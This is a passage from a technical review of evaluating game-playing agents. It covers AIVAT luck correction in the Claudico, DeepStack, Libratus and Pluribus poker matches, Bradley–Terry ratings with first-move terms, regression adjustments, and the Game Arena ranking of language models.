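Kim and Sandholm's remedy is to settle the value estimates before looking at the evaluation data. Evaluators can safely learn the estimates from other games, or split the data so that the estimates for each hand come only from other hands. Kim and Sandholm know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they state that the original Pluribus results were correct. But a small standard error doesn't rule out a violation, because the manipulated scores had small standard errors too. Evaluators can avoid suspicion by publishing the value function, or a dated record of it, before the match.

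Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands whose value estimates are uncertain. On the Pluribus data, this weighting reduced the standard error of their correction from 9.9 to 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands, which they equate to needing 43% fewer hands. Raw winnings had a standard error of 8.8, lower than that of the unweighted correction, so the saving over no correction is about 27%.

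Weighting can also introduce bias. If an agent plays worst in the large, complicated pots that are hardest to evaluate, giving those pots less weight makes it look better than it is. Kim and Sandholm estimate the bias in their test at 0.3 big blinds per 100 hands, much smaller than the reduction in standard error. Access to the agent's strategy would have reduced the standard error far more. The developers of Pluribus knew its action probabilities, and their AIVAT scores for the same hands had a standard error of 2.5.

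### Games without a full description

All these methods need the probability of each chance event and some way to estimate its effect. In card games, the probabilities are known exactly, and decades of research help with estimating the effects. Complex simulations are harder because nobody can list every possible course of, say, a robot football match. White and Bowling suggest making a correction each time the software calls its random number generator, by comparing the state of the game just before and just after the call. They did not test the idea, but it should work wherever the evaluator controls the simulator and can calculate the average effect of each call.

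Much less of the luck in conversational games can be corrected this way. In Werewolf, the software deals the roles with known probabilities, and self-play gives an estimate of each role's value. Under Game Arena's adopted rules, a villager wins 56.7% of games and a Werewolf 43.3%. An evaluator could therefore add about 10 percentage points for each game an agent played as a Werewolf and subtract about 3 for each game it played on the village side. But this would remove only about 1% of the variance in who wins. Most of the rest comes from what the players say and whom they believe, and nobody knows the probability of a persuasive accusation or has a reliable estimate of its value.

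## Poker matches between programs and professionals

Professionals play slowly and have to be paid, so matches against them produce far fewer hands than matches between programs. In the four best-known cases, how the organisers controlled for luck largely determined what they could claim. Claudico, DeepStack and Libratus played two-player no-limit hold'em, and Pluribus played the six-player game. The margins below are in big blinds per 100 hands from the program's side, with standard errors in brackets.

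| Program | Hands | Professionals | Luck control | Margin in chips | AIVAT estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | 4 | Mirrored hands | −9.2 (about 5) | none |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 44,852 | 33 | AIVAT | +49.2 (about 11) | +48.6 (about 2) |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | 4 | Mirrored hands | +14.7 (about 4) | none |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 10,000 | 13, five at a time | AIVAT | −7.0 (8.8) | +4.8 (2.5) |

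For comparison, Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual win rate at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

Doug Polk, Jason Les, Dong Kim and Bjorn Li each played 20,000 hands against Claudico at a Pittsburgh casino. For the mirrored hands, Polk was paired with Les and Kim with Li, and partners played in separate rooms. Together the four finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands.

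Carnegie Mellon University, where Claudico was developed, called this a "statistical tie". The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), quotes the project's leader, Tuomas Sandholm, calling such a tie "a tremendous achievement". Polk disagreed, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015) he doubted that the researchers would have called it a tie if Claudico had been ahead. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Sam Ganzfried, another of Claudico's developers, calls the result "a relatively decisive win for the humans", significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

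If those are ordinary two-sided levels, the standard error was between 4.7 and 5.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and the 95% interval runs from roughly a tie to a loss of 18 to 20. Because a tie is at the edge of that interval, the match was evidence that the professionals were better, though not quite enough to meet the usual standard. The organisers would have needed a narrow interval around zero to show that the two sides were about equal.

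The individual totals are harder to interpret because each includes the luck of the cards, which cancels only when partners' results are added together. Li finished 529,033 chips ahead and Les 80,482 behind. As pairs, Kim and Li won 15.0 big blinds per 100 hands, and Polk and Les won 3.3. The organisers nevertheless tied players' pay to individual profit, which gave everyone a reason to play well but also rewarded good cards. Each player received $10,000, plus a share of $60,000 in proportion to how far that player's profit exceeded the lowest of the four. By that formula, Li earned about $44,700 and Les $10,000.

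Partway through the match, Claudico's developers removed its very large bets because they thought it was bluffing with the wrong hands. The margin is therefore an average over more than one version of the program. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, the very large bets had been making money.

### DeepStack and Libratus

The DeepStack team, led from the University of Alberta, recruited 33 professionals through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks. Only 11 finished. The three best performers received prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

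DeepStack won by 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands in chips and 48.6 after correction with AIVAT. The raw margin was more than four standard errors from zero, enough to claim an overall win without the correction. AIVAT was more useful for judging the results against individual players. It showed DeepStack significantly ahead of 10 of the 11 players who finished, although 3,000 hands are normally too few to judge a result against one player.

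The players who dropped out raised DeepStack's overall margin substantially. Those who finished lost 39.4 big blinds per 100 hands after correction. The overall figure was 48.6, so the other 22 players must have lost about 74 per 100 over their roughly 11,900 hands, which is close to the 75 or so they would have lost by folding every hand. The 39.4 is therefore a better guide to how DeepStack performs against professionals who are trying, though it is based on only a third of the players recruited.

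Libratus, Claudico's successor, played four professionals over 20 days in January 2017, using mirrored hands and with a prize pool of $200,000. It finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. The big blind was 100 chips, so Libratus won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Its developers reported a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that a program with no advantage would do this well by luck about once in 5,000 matches.

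The organisers had scheduled 50% more hands than in the Claudico match, which alone would shrink the standard error by only about 18%. The larger margin did more to make the result conclusive. If Libratus had won by 5 big blinds per 100 hands, an excellent rate for a professional, 120,000 mirrored hands would probably not have made the result conclusive.

### Pluribus lost chips and won after correction

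Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon and Facebook developed, played 10,000 hands over 12 days at tables with five professionals from a pool of 13, each of whom had won at least $1 million at poker. The professionals shared $50,000, receiving between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on their results after a correction for luck.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that Pluribus won 4.77 big blinds per 100 hands after correction, with a standard error of 2.50. Kim and Sandholm later calculated from the published hands that, without the correction, Pluribus had lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 70,000 chips in total.

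Public accounts did not always distinguish clearly between luck-adjusted and actual winnings. Facebook's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* (2019) states that Pluribus "won decisively" and would have won about $5 per hand if each chip had been worth a dollar. The announcement explains the luck correction but does not mention that, without it, Pluribus would have lost about $7 per hand. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* reported that Pluribus "raked in" about $480 from its opponents every 100 hands, although it actually lost chips overall.

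The corrected win and the raw loss are compatible. Both estimate Pluribus's long-run average profit against these opponents, because AIVAT's corrections average zero, but the raw figure is much less precise. A player whose true win rate is 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands would lose chips in about 29% of matches with this much variance from luck. If the luck that AIVAT removed was independent of the noise that remained, the gap of 11.8 between the two figures has a standard error of about 8.4, and Pluribus would have luck this bad in about one match in 12.

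The professionals' results help show where Pluribus's bad luck came from. Brown and Sandholm list each player's win rate after subtracting the estimated value of the private cards everyone was dealt. Multiplying each rate by the number of hands played and adding up all 13 gives a combined gain of about 725 big blinds. On this measure, Pluribus lost about 7.3 big blinds per 100 hands, almost the same as its raw loss, so the private cards as a whole neither helped nor hurt it much. Most of the correction must come from the shared cards, Pluribus's own random choices, and the averaging over other hands it might have held.

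Outsiders cannot check that part of the calculation because it requires Pluribus's unpublished action probabilities. Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the luck of the cards. Their estimates ranged from a loss of 2.2 to a loss of 9.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors of at least 7.5, which is too imprecise to confirm or contradict the published win. Kim and Sandholm say the original results were correct, but their assurance is not independent because Sandholm is an author of both papers.

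### How strong the evidence for Pluribus is

Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which gives the probability that a program with no advantage would do at least this well by luck. This p-value was 0.028, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-tailed test also counts equally extreme losses, which doubles the p-value to 0.056. The corresponding 95% confidence interval for the program's result runs from a loss of 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands to a win of 9.7.

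A one-tailed test is reasonable when the only question is whether a program is profitable, provided the researchers choose it in advance. If Ganzfried's levels are two-sided, the professionals' win over Claudico had a two-tailed p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, so a one-tailed test would have made it statistically significant at the 5% level. On that reading, their win was about as statistically secure as Pluribus's win over professionals. Carnegie Mellon called the Claudico match a tie but quotes Sandholm describing Pluribus's result as "superhuman performance".

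The professionals played 13 more hands than the 10,000 requested, and Pluribus gained about 33 big blinds in them after correction. Brown and Sandholm correctly left these hands out. Including them raises the win rate to 5.09 and lowers the two-tailed p-value to about 0.042, which crosses the significance threshold, but the evidence is about equally strong either way. Facebook gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.021, which matches the calculation with the extra hands included.

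A second experiment gives considerably stronger evidence. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, both highly successful tournament players, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000. To reduce luck further, Brown and Sandholm replayed every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the person's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the person's. This comparison is fair because a copy of Pluribus playing five other copies must break even on average.

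Ferguson and Elias lost an average of 3.27 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.49. Pooling both experiments gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.002, or 0.004 two-tailed. Pluribus therefore very likely had an advantage over the professionals it faced, taken as a group.

Pluribus may not have been better than the best professionals it played, because a player at a six-player table can profit by beating the weaker opponents while losing to the strongest. The participant who played the most hands (9,121) won 14.2 big blinds per 100 hands after the simpler correction, with a standard error of 8.6. That player may have been better than Pluribus or just lucky. Brown and Sandholm caution that the individual results support no meaningful conclusions.

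Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, played against five copies of Pluribus after the paper was finished. He lost 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands over 5,000 hands, with a standard error of 1.0, so the 95% interval for Pluribus's advantage over him runs from −1.5 to +2.5. Pluribus's average advantage over Loeliger, Ferguson and Elias is still 2.3 big blinds per 100 hands, but the match against Loeliger gives little reason to think that Pluribus was better than him.

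### Opponents, motivation and adaptation

Luck correction estimates how a program would do on average against these professionals if they played as they did that week. The organisers' choice of opponents and conditions determines how far the result applies to other players.

Claudico's opponents were probably close to the best available. Polk ranked himself first in the world at two-player no-limit hold'em, Kim second and Li third, and other players' lists also put Polk first. These rankings are subjective, but they reflect who beats whom and who avoids playing whom. DeepStack's opponents were professionals who volunteered through a federation and were not selected as two-player specialists. Pluribus's opponents were accomplished, but the organisers chose five each day from those who were available.

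It is difficult to know how hard the professionals tried. In the main Pluribus experiment, they earned about $1 per hand on average, or roughly $180 an hour at the usual pace. Improving by 5 big blinds per 100 hands earned a player an extra $0.25 per hand, compared with $5 per hand in a real game with the same blinds in dollars. The pay may have been enough to motivate people who also wanted to beat a famous program, but it was far less than they could win or lose in their ordinary games.

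Claudico's opponents also had reason to be tired. The Los Angeles Times reported that they played from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m. and often stayed up for hours afterwards to study the day's hands. By the end, Kim said, "We all just want to wrap up." Fatigue did not affect Claudico, which played all four of them. Pluribus's opponents had easier conditions. They played from home, typically for four hours a day, with regular breaks and no time limit on decisions. However, most played several tables at once, which may have reduced their concentration.

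Adaptation can help either side. Claudico had prepared strategies for only a limited set of bet sizes, so it treated any other bet as the nearest size in that set. As a result, it once acted as though it had put in about 7,000 chips when it had put in nearly 10,000, half its stack, and it folded a hand worth playing. Polk considered this rounding Claudico's biggest weakness, and players who knew about it could choose awkward bet sizes on purpose. If the professionals were still learning to do so when the match ended, their average margin understates how well they would have done in a rematch. Libratus's developers anticipated the problem, and each night their software worked out responses to the bet sizes opponents had used to probe for gaps.

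Pluribus's opponents had less opportunity to learn. They knew which player was the program, but half of them played 2,560 hands or fewer. *Pluribus*, an online discussion by gwern, quotes the program's co-developer Noam Brown as saying that its results did not decline over the 12 days and that the professionals seemed not to have found weaknesses. It also quotes a press report that Elias found weaknesses in an earlier version, which the developers then retrained. An anonymous commenter there says that one participant thought the final version still had weaknesses. That is weak evidence, but 10,000 hands spread over 13 people were too few to rule out such weaknesses.

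### GTO Wizard AI against Slumbot

Matches between programs avoid the problems of fatigue and pay, and they can run for much longer. GTO Wizard AI's match against Slumbot in 2022 lasted 150,000 hands. GTO Wizard AI won by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, with an uncertainty of ±4.1 that Provost and colleagues do not define. It was clearly the better player whether that figure is a standard error, which gives a 95% interval of about 11 to 27, or already a 95% margin, which gives an interval of about 15 to 24.

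The size of the uncertainty suggests that it is a standard error from raw winnings. A standard error of 4.1 would imply a standard deviation of about 16 big blinds per hand, not far from the 13 that *AIVAT* reports for uncorrected play. If 4.1 were a 95% margin, the standard deviation would be about 8, which would be surprisingly low without some correction for luck.

The match does not show how GTO Wizard AI would do against people. Provost and colleagues call it superhuman, but Slumbot was only the strongest program that the public could play against. Slumbot also works out its strategy in advance for a limited set of bet sizes, as Claudico largely did, and Provost and colleagues say this makes it exploitable. A program could beat Slumbot by a wide margin partly by handling unusual bets better, and a professional who knew about the weakness might do the same.

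## Ratings that include a term for the side played

Agents often play some sides more than others, even when the organisers planned a balanced schedule, because games crash or a tournament stops early. Results from a public server can also be uneven because nobody controlled the seating. Evaluators can correct for this by adding a term for the side played to the rating model, which then estimates the value of each side together with the agents' strengths.

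Davidson and Beaver added a side term to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes their model as

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j + \frac{\alpha}{2}x$$

Here θ is an agent's strength on a logarithmic scale where one unit is about 174 Elo points. The variable *x* is 1 if agent *i* moves first and −1 if agent *j* does, so α/2 is the value of moving first.

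Suppose A beats B in 70% of games when A moves first and in 50% when B does. The log-odds are 0.847 and 0, which gives two equations:

$$\theta_A - \theta_B + \frac{\alpha}{2} = 0.847, \qquad \theta_A - \theta_B - \frac{\alpha}{2} = 0$$

A's lead is half the sum of its log-odds of winning when moving first and when moving second, which comes to 0.424, or 74 Elo points. The value of moving first is half the difference between them, which in this example is also 74 points.

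Now suppose A moved first in 180 of 200 games. It would win 126 of those and 10 of the other 20, or 68% overall. That win rate implies a lead of 131 points without a side term, but with the term the lead is still 74 points.

| A's games moving first and second | Rating model | A's lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 and 20 | No side term | 131 | 79 to 183 |
| 180 and 20 | Side term | 74 | −7 to 155 |
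| 100 and 100 | No side term | 70 | 21 to 120 |
| 100 and 100 | Side term | 74 | 23 to 124 |

The first interval excludes the true lead of 74. The side term removes that bias, but the corrected interval is wide because it depends heavily on the 20 games in which A moved second. With sides split this unevenly, the 200 games are only as informative as about 77 balanced ones.

In a larger tournament, the games between every pair of agents help to estimate the same side term. If the value of moving first were already known from other games, A's interval would shrink from ±81 points to about ±52.

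When the seats are balanced, leaving out the side term shrinks A's lead only from 74 points to 70, because averaging the two seats moves the win rate slightly towards 50%.

The same term can measure a judge's preference for whichever answer it reads first, as in *BioDisco* (2025) and *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (Fathullah and Gales, 2025).

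### When the games cannot separate side from skill

If A moves first in every game and wins 70%, its log-odds of winning are equivalent to 147 Elo points. That figure is the sum of A's lead in skill and the value of moving first. A may be much stronger than its opponent in a fair game, or no stronger in a game that greatly favours the first mover. More games on the same schedule would not show which.

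The same problem arises when one group of agents always moves first against another group. Evaluators can still compare agents within a group through their shared opponents, but the gap between the groups could be due to skill, the effect of moving first, or both.

Having one agent play both seats may not be enough to separate skill from seat advantage. Suppose A always moves first against B, B always moves first against C, and A and C never meet. If the first mover wins more often, each agent could be stronger than the next, or all three could be equally skilled and moving first could be an advantage. Games between A and C would distinguish these explanations, because A's skill advantage over C would combine its advantage over B with B's advantage over C, while the advantage of moving first would be no larger than in the other games.

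Evaluators can also use an outside estimate of the advantage of playing a side. *LLM CHESS* (2025) calculates a language model's rating from its results as Black against opponents of known strength, then adds a constant for White's advantage. If the constant is wrong, every model's rating shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same but comparisons with people's ratings become less accurate.

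A fixed constant also assumes that playing White helps every agent equally. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes an extreme exception, a small language model that played chess well as White and lost every game as Black. In its training games, a strong engine had always played White. The model's estimated rating was 2000 based on its games as White and 1301 based on all its games. No constant that suits ordinary players would account for that gap.

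Bayesian methods produce ratings even when the game results alone don't determine them, because they combine the results with a prior, a statement of which values were plausible beforehand. *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) presents software that does this for Bradley–Terry models with side terms. A prior is a sensible way to rate an agent that won all its games, which would otherwise get an infinite rating. But if no agent ever changes seats, the prior alone determines how much of the result is attributed to skill, and more data will not correct a bad prior.

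*LocusRL* (2026), a study of language models trained to play competitive games, had a similar problem and did not fit a more complex model to address it. The study used three random seeds to train each version. For Qwen, one of the language models, the difference under study appeared in only one seed, which was also the only seed whose evaluation had a labelling mismatch. Either the seed or the mismatch could have caused the difference, and no regression on those games could separate the two.

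### When the advantage depends on strength

The Davidson–Beaver model uses one value of α for everyone. Glickman's model lets both the first-move advantage and the chance of a draw change with the average strength of the two players. Let *m* be that average, (θᵢ + θⱼ)/2. The three possible results have the weights

$$\begin{aligned}
i \text{ wins:}\quad & \exp\!\left(\theta_i + \tfrac{x}{4}(\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 m)\right)\\
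j \text{ wins:}\quad & \exp\!\left(\theta_j - \tfrac{x}{4}(\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 m)\right)\\
\text{draw:}\quad & \exp\!\left(\beta_0 + (1+\beta_1)m\right)
\end{aligned}$$

and each result's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all three. Among games that somebody wins, this is the Davidson–Beaver model with α replaced by α₀ + α₁*m*. If α₁ is positive, White's advantage grows with strength. If β₁ is positive, so does the chance of a draw.

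Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments of 2006 to 2019. These tournaments suit the purpose because entrants vary widely in strength and typically play nine games each. The strength estimates also used each player's rating before the tournament.

| Parameter | What it measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₀ | White's advantage between players rated 1500 | 0.363 | 0.289 to 0.434 |
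| α₁ | Change in that advantage per 174 rating points | 0.037 | 0.000 to 0.074 |
| β₀ | Tendency to draw between players rated 1500 | −0.471 | −0.505 to −0.437 |
| β₁ | Change in that tendency per 174 rating points | 0.120 | 0.103 to 0.138 |

White clearly has an advantage, and stronger players clearly draw more. The evidence that White's advantage grows with strength is weaker, because the interval for α₁ reaches zero. The estimated growth is also small. White wins 54.5% of decisive games between two players rated 1500 and 55.4% between two rated about 1850.

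If White's advantage is ignored, the draw rate rises from 23.8% to 28.4% over the same range. Glickman gives the second figure as 48.9%, but this appears to be an arithmetic error, because putting the fitted values into the model's equation gives 28.4%. The 28.4% figure is also closer to the 35% draw rate among players rated 2100 or above in Brams and Ismail's data.

Brams and Ismail's data suggest that the model's straight-line trend is too shallow for top players. For two players rated 2700, the model predicts that White wins 58% of decisive games and that 42% of games are drawn. Brams and Ismail report that, among players rated 2700 or higher, White wins 64% of decisive games and 58% of games are drawn. Glickman acknowledges that a straight line may miss more complicated patterns and suggests replacing it with a smooth curve.

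Glickman also compared six versions of the model using the deviance information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better. The full version scored 43,821, and the version with a constant advantage for White scored 44,086. Glickman treats a difference of two or three points as meaningful, so the gap of 265 would strongly favor the full version, but the scores are probably noisy and the interval for α₁ is a better guide. A parameter like α₁, whose interval barely reaches zero, would normally improve the score by only a few points. A version with no advantage for White also scored better than the version with a constant one, at 43,956, which is hard to reconcile with the clear advantage in the estimates.

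Glickman first looked at 11,802 decisive games from international tournaments and called the link between rating and White's advantage "less conclusive" than the link between rating and draws. In *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, Edwards (2025) finds no convincing case in those games for a significant effect of colour, and leaves colour out because organisers usually balance it.

Online chess gives stronger evidence that White's advantage grows with players' skill. In *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis*, Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025) studied fast games on Lichess, which assigns colours at random. Playing White raised the log-odds of winning by 0.091 for players rated 1700 to 1900 and by 0.25 for grandmasters. In an even match, this means the chance of winning is about 2 percentage points higher with White than with Black for the first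 group, and 6 points higher for the second.

### What a constant term gets wrong

If the advantage depends on the agents' strength, a constant side term corrects some ratings too much and others too little. Suppose moving first is worth 20 Elo points among weak agents and 100 among strong ones, and the fitted term is 60. A strong agent that moves first in 80% of its games against other strong agents gains about 60 points from the schedule, because it has the advantage in 80% of games and faces it in 20%. The model subtracts only 36 points, so the agent's rating is 24 too high. A weak agent with the same schedule against weak opponents gains 12 points but loses 36, so its rating is 24 too low.

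Neither error occurs if both agents move first half the time, because there is then no imbalance to correct. This is a good reason to balance the seats even when the rating model has a side term.

How a model treats draws can matter even more than its side term. Edwards gives an example with two players whose scores are 48 and 24, counting each draw as half a win. With no draws, the first player is twice as strong on the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 120 Elo points. The same scores can also come from 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws, in which case a model that estimates strength from wins and losses, as Glickman's does, rates the first player four times as strong, a lead of 241 points. Counting draws as half-wins gives 120 points in both cases. Edwards prefers to estimate strengths this way first and the tendency to draw afterwards.

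### Adjusting for maps, seeds and opponents

Evaluators can include other conditions in the same way as the seat. In a game with numerical scores and several players, a regression might take the form

score = average + agent + seat + opponents + map + seed + remaining noise

The regression estimates every term at once, so it compares agents as though they had all played under the same conditions. This works only if the agents' conditions overlap enough. If one agent played only on the easiest map and no other agent played on that map, the regression can't separate the agent's skill from the map's effect.

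In a two-player game that one side must win, a map matters only if it favours a seat, so the evaluator can give each map its own value of α. Seeds need more care because there may be thousands of them. If each seed appears in only one game, its term can fit that game's result perfectly, which leaves no information for comparing the agents. The regression gives the same answer as averaging the two scores when each seed appears in a mirrored pair.

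Adjustment is most necessary when stronger agents systematically get better seats. *Swiss-system chess tournaments and unfairness* (2024) found this in tournaments with an odd number of rounds, where some players get an extra game with White. Each additional rating point made a player about 0.07% more likely to get the extra game, so comparing players who did and did not get it, without adjusting for rating, would attribute some of the effect of skill to colour.

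The study instead matched players who had similar chances of getting the extra White game. In 11-round tournaments, those who got it scored 0.568 points more in total. That is far more than colour alone would explain, since playing White instead of Black in one game is worth only about a tenth of a point. The excess could be luck, or the matched players may have differed in a way the study did not measure. Regression has the same weakness, because it can adjust only for recorded differences.

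### Roles with few games

An agent may have too few games in some roles for a reliable separate estimate. Partial pooling combines its own results with the average for all agents in that role:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{own average} + (1-w) \times \text{pool average}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

Here *n* is the agent's number of games in the role, σ² is the variance of a single result, and τ² is the variance of true ability between agents. An agent's own results get more weight as it plays more games.

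Suppose agents win 60% of their games as the Seer on average, and their true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. One agent has won seven of its eight games as the Seer. A single result has a variance of 0.24, so *w*, the weight on the agent's own record, is 8/(8 + 24), or 25%. Its estimated win rate is therefore about 67%, compared with a raw rate of 88%. After 200 games, *w* would be 89%, leaving the pool average a weight of 11%.

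Partial pooling usually makes estimates more accurate overall, but it underrates an exceptional agent until that agent has played enough games. An evaluator looking for unusual abilities, such as a rare talent for deception, should also publish the unpooled results.

Gee and colleagues used this approach to test whether a recent win makes a player more likely to win again. They estimated the effect separately for each player and pulled the estimates towards a common average. They found little evidence of an effect shared by all players, though a few individuals may have one. The same method would suit cases where the effect of the side played differs between language models, as in the strategy games of Yuan and colleagues. Each model would have its own side term, and the estimates based on the least data would move furthest towards the average.

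### What not to adjust for

Adding terms can also make a comparison worse. An evaluator should not adjust for anything the agent caused, because that removes part of the skill the evaluation is meant to measure.

Suppose A and B play a board game in which whoever has more pieces after 20 moves wins 90% of the time. A is better at keeping its pieces and is ahead at that point in 70% of games. It therefore wins

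0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

which is equivalent to a lead of 115 Elo points. A regression that adjusts for surviving pieces would compare the agents only when they had the same advantage. It would find that each wins 90% of games when ahead, and conclude that they are equally good. All of A's skill lies in getting ahead, and the adjustment removes it.

Game length causes a similar problem. Suppose half of the games end early and A wins 80% of them by exploiting B's mistakes, but A wins only 40% of the long games. A wins 60% overall, but someone who studied only the long games would conclude that B was stronger. Illegal moves, timeouts and the number of words written also depend partly on the agent.

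Such terms are useful for explaining why agents win. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 language models on games in which a player tries to discover a hidden rule using feedback from another language model, the oracle. Its regression on 1,200 games included a term for each language model, one for errors by the oracle, and one for the player's confirmation bias, a preference for tests that would support its current guess. This is a reasonable way to study how strategy relates to success, but the terms for the language models would be a poor ranking of skill, because they compare models as if all had the same confirmation bias, and avoiding that bias is part of the skill.

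Adjusting for the oracle's errors is fairer because a different model makes them. But a player that asks more complicated questions might cause more of these errors, and the adjustment would then remove some of the effect of the player's own choices.

A safe rule is to adjust only for things settled before the agent's first action, such as its seat, opponent, map and deal. Corrections for luck, such as AIVAT, can also use cards dealt later, because these corrections average zero whatever the agents do.

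### A ten-game rating without a side term

The Game Arena ranking of November 2026 relies on balanced seats instead of a term for the side played. It covers 39 language models and 147,015 episodes of ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word-association game. Plomecka and colleagues reduce each episode to a win, draw or loss and fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the results.

Each episode has a weight of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of episodes of that game, so every game has the same total weight. Without the weights, poker, with 29,932 episodes, would count more than three times as much as chess, with 8,838.

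| Place | Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416 to 432 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354 to 368 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349 to 364 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306 to 321 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277 to 290 |

The overall rating does not show the large differences between games. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six of the nine games it played and second in two others, but it came last of 39 models at Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game about enclosing squares. The model has no poker rating.

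The scheduler plays mirrored pairs, so the seats should nearly balance without a side term. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which rates language models at strategy board games, also omits a side term and balances the seats.

Plomecka and colleagues tested their scheduler on simulated tournaments among 30 agents of known strength. In one set of 50 tournaments, the first seat was worth 60 Elo points and draws were possible. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.992 with the agents' true order, the same as in tournaments with no seat advantage. The scheduler played about 70% fewer episodes than a full schedule, which reached a correlation of 0.995.

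The simulation shows that mirrored seats work when the scheduler always plays both games. It does not cover cases where one game of a pair is missing, or where some agents benefit from the first seat more than others. The simulated advantage was also smaller than some real ones. In Dark Hex, moving first is worth about 82 points, and the advantage in Four in a Row, Game Arena's version of Connect Four, may be larger between strong players.

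A few missing games should have little effect on the ratings. If a model moved first in 52% of its Dark Hex games instead of 50%, its Dark Hex rating would rise by about 3 points, while the interval for that rating is typically about 25 points either way. Dark Hex is also only one of ten games in the overall rating.

Plomecka and colleagues could still add a side term for each game with very little extra work. It would correct any small imbalance and measure the seat advantage for current models. The 12,314 episodes of Dark Hex, for example, are enough to estimate the first mover's win rate to within about one percentage point.

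The choice of how to combine the games affects the middle of the ranking more than the top. Plomecka and colleagues recalculated it under six other rules:

- giving each pair of models equal weight
- giving each category of games equal weight
- averaging the win probabilities predicted by each game's ratings
- averaging actual win rates over games
- averaging each model's rank over games
- pooling all episodes without weights

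Between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models changed order, depending on the rule, and no model moved more than five places. The top four were the same under every rule except equal weight for categories, which put GPT-5.5 fourth and GPT-6 Astra fifth. Removing any single game also left the same four models at the top. These checks don't test for seat bias, because they all use the same episodes.

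The ratings are more sensitive to which opponents a model plays. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and letting the scheduler add it back, with results drawn from the fitted ratings for each game. The three highest-rated models ended 61 to 71 points below their ratings from the real episodes, while GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker models, ended 22 points above its own.

These gaps are up to ten times the typical margin of error of 7 points, and Plomecka and colleagues show that luck does not explain them. The simulated scheduler played fewer lopsided matchups than the real one. When two models were at least 400 Elo points apart in a game, it almost always stopped after two episodes, while the real scheduler played an average of 6.9. A single rating cannot describe a model that is excellent at one game and poor at another, so the result depends on which matchups are played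 most. Playing mostly close ones pulls ratings towards the middle.

The published intervals show how much the ratings would vary if the same matchups were played again, not how much they would change under a different schedule. An evaluator could reduce the schedule's effect by rating each game separately and then averaging, as the third alternative rule does, because a single rating would no longer have to fit a model's results in different games.

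## Individual credit in team games with unequal roles

A side term works in two-player games because each side's result is attributable to one agent. In a team game, several agents share the result, and the evaluator has to decide how much of it to attribute to each.

### Why a team's win is weak evidence

When one model plays every seat under Game Arena's adopted Werewolf rules, a player on the village side is 13 percentage points more likely to win than a Werewolf. One player's skill usually matters much less. If replacing an average village player with a stronger model raises the village's win rate by 3 points, it would take about 2,100 games with each model to distinguish that difference from luck. If teammates' effects are additive, filling all six village seats with the stronger model raises the win rate by 18 points, and about 60 games with each model are enough. Needing far fewer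 games is a strong practical reason to let one model fill a whole team, as He and colleagues did.

Team size also affects how much credit a win deserves. In the video game *Among Us*, secret impostors try to kill the crewmates, who complete tasks and vote out suspects. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes a pilot test of a similar game with GPT-4.1-mini playing every role. Two impostors won all five games against four crewmates, four of five against five, and two of five against six. With so few games, luck would produce a gap as large as the one between four and six crewmates about one time in six. Still, the trend is in the expected direction, and an impostor's record against fewer crewmates should count for less than the same record against more.

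Other players' mistakes can decide a game before an agent has done much. The top-ranked small agent at Secret Mafia in the MindGames competition made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them. An opponent's error ended 61 of the games. Games cut short by errors averaged fewer than three turns, compared with the normal 8 to 12. *MINDGAMES* therefore treats the Secret Mafia ranking mainly as a measure of how well agents survive other agents' failures.

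### Group Elo, TrueSkill and OpenSkill

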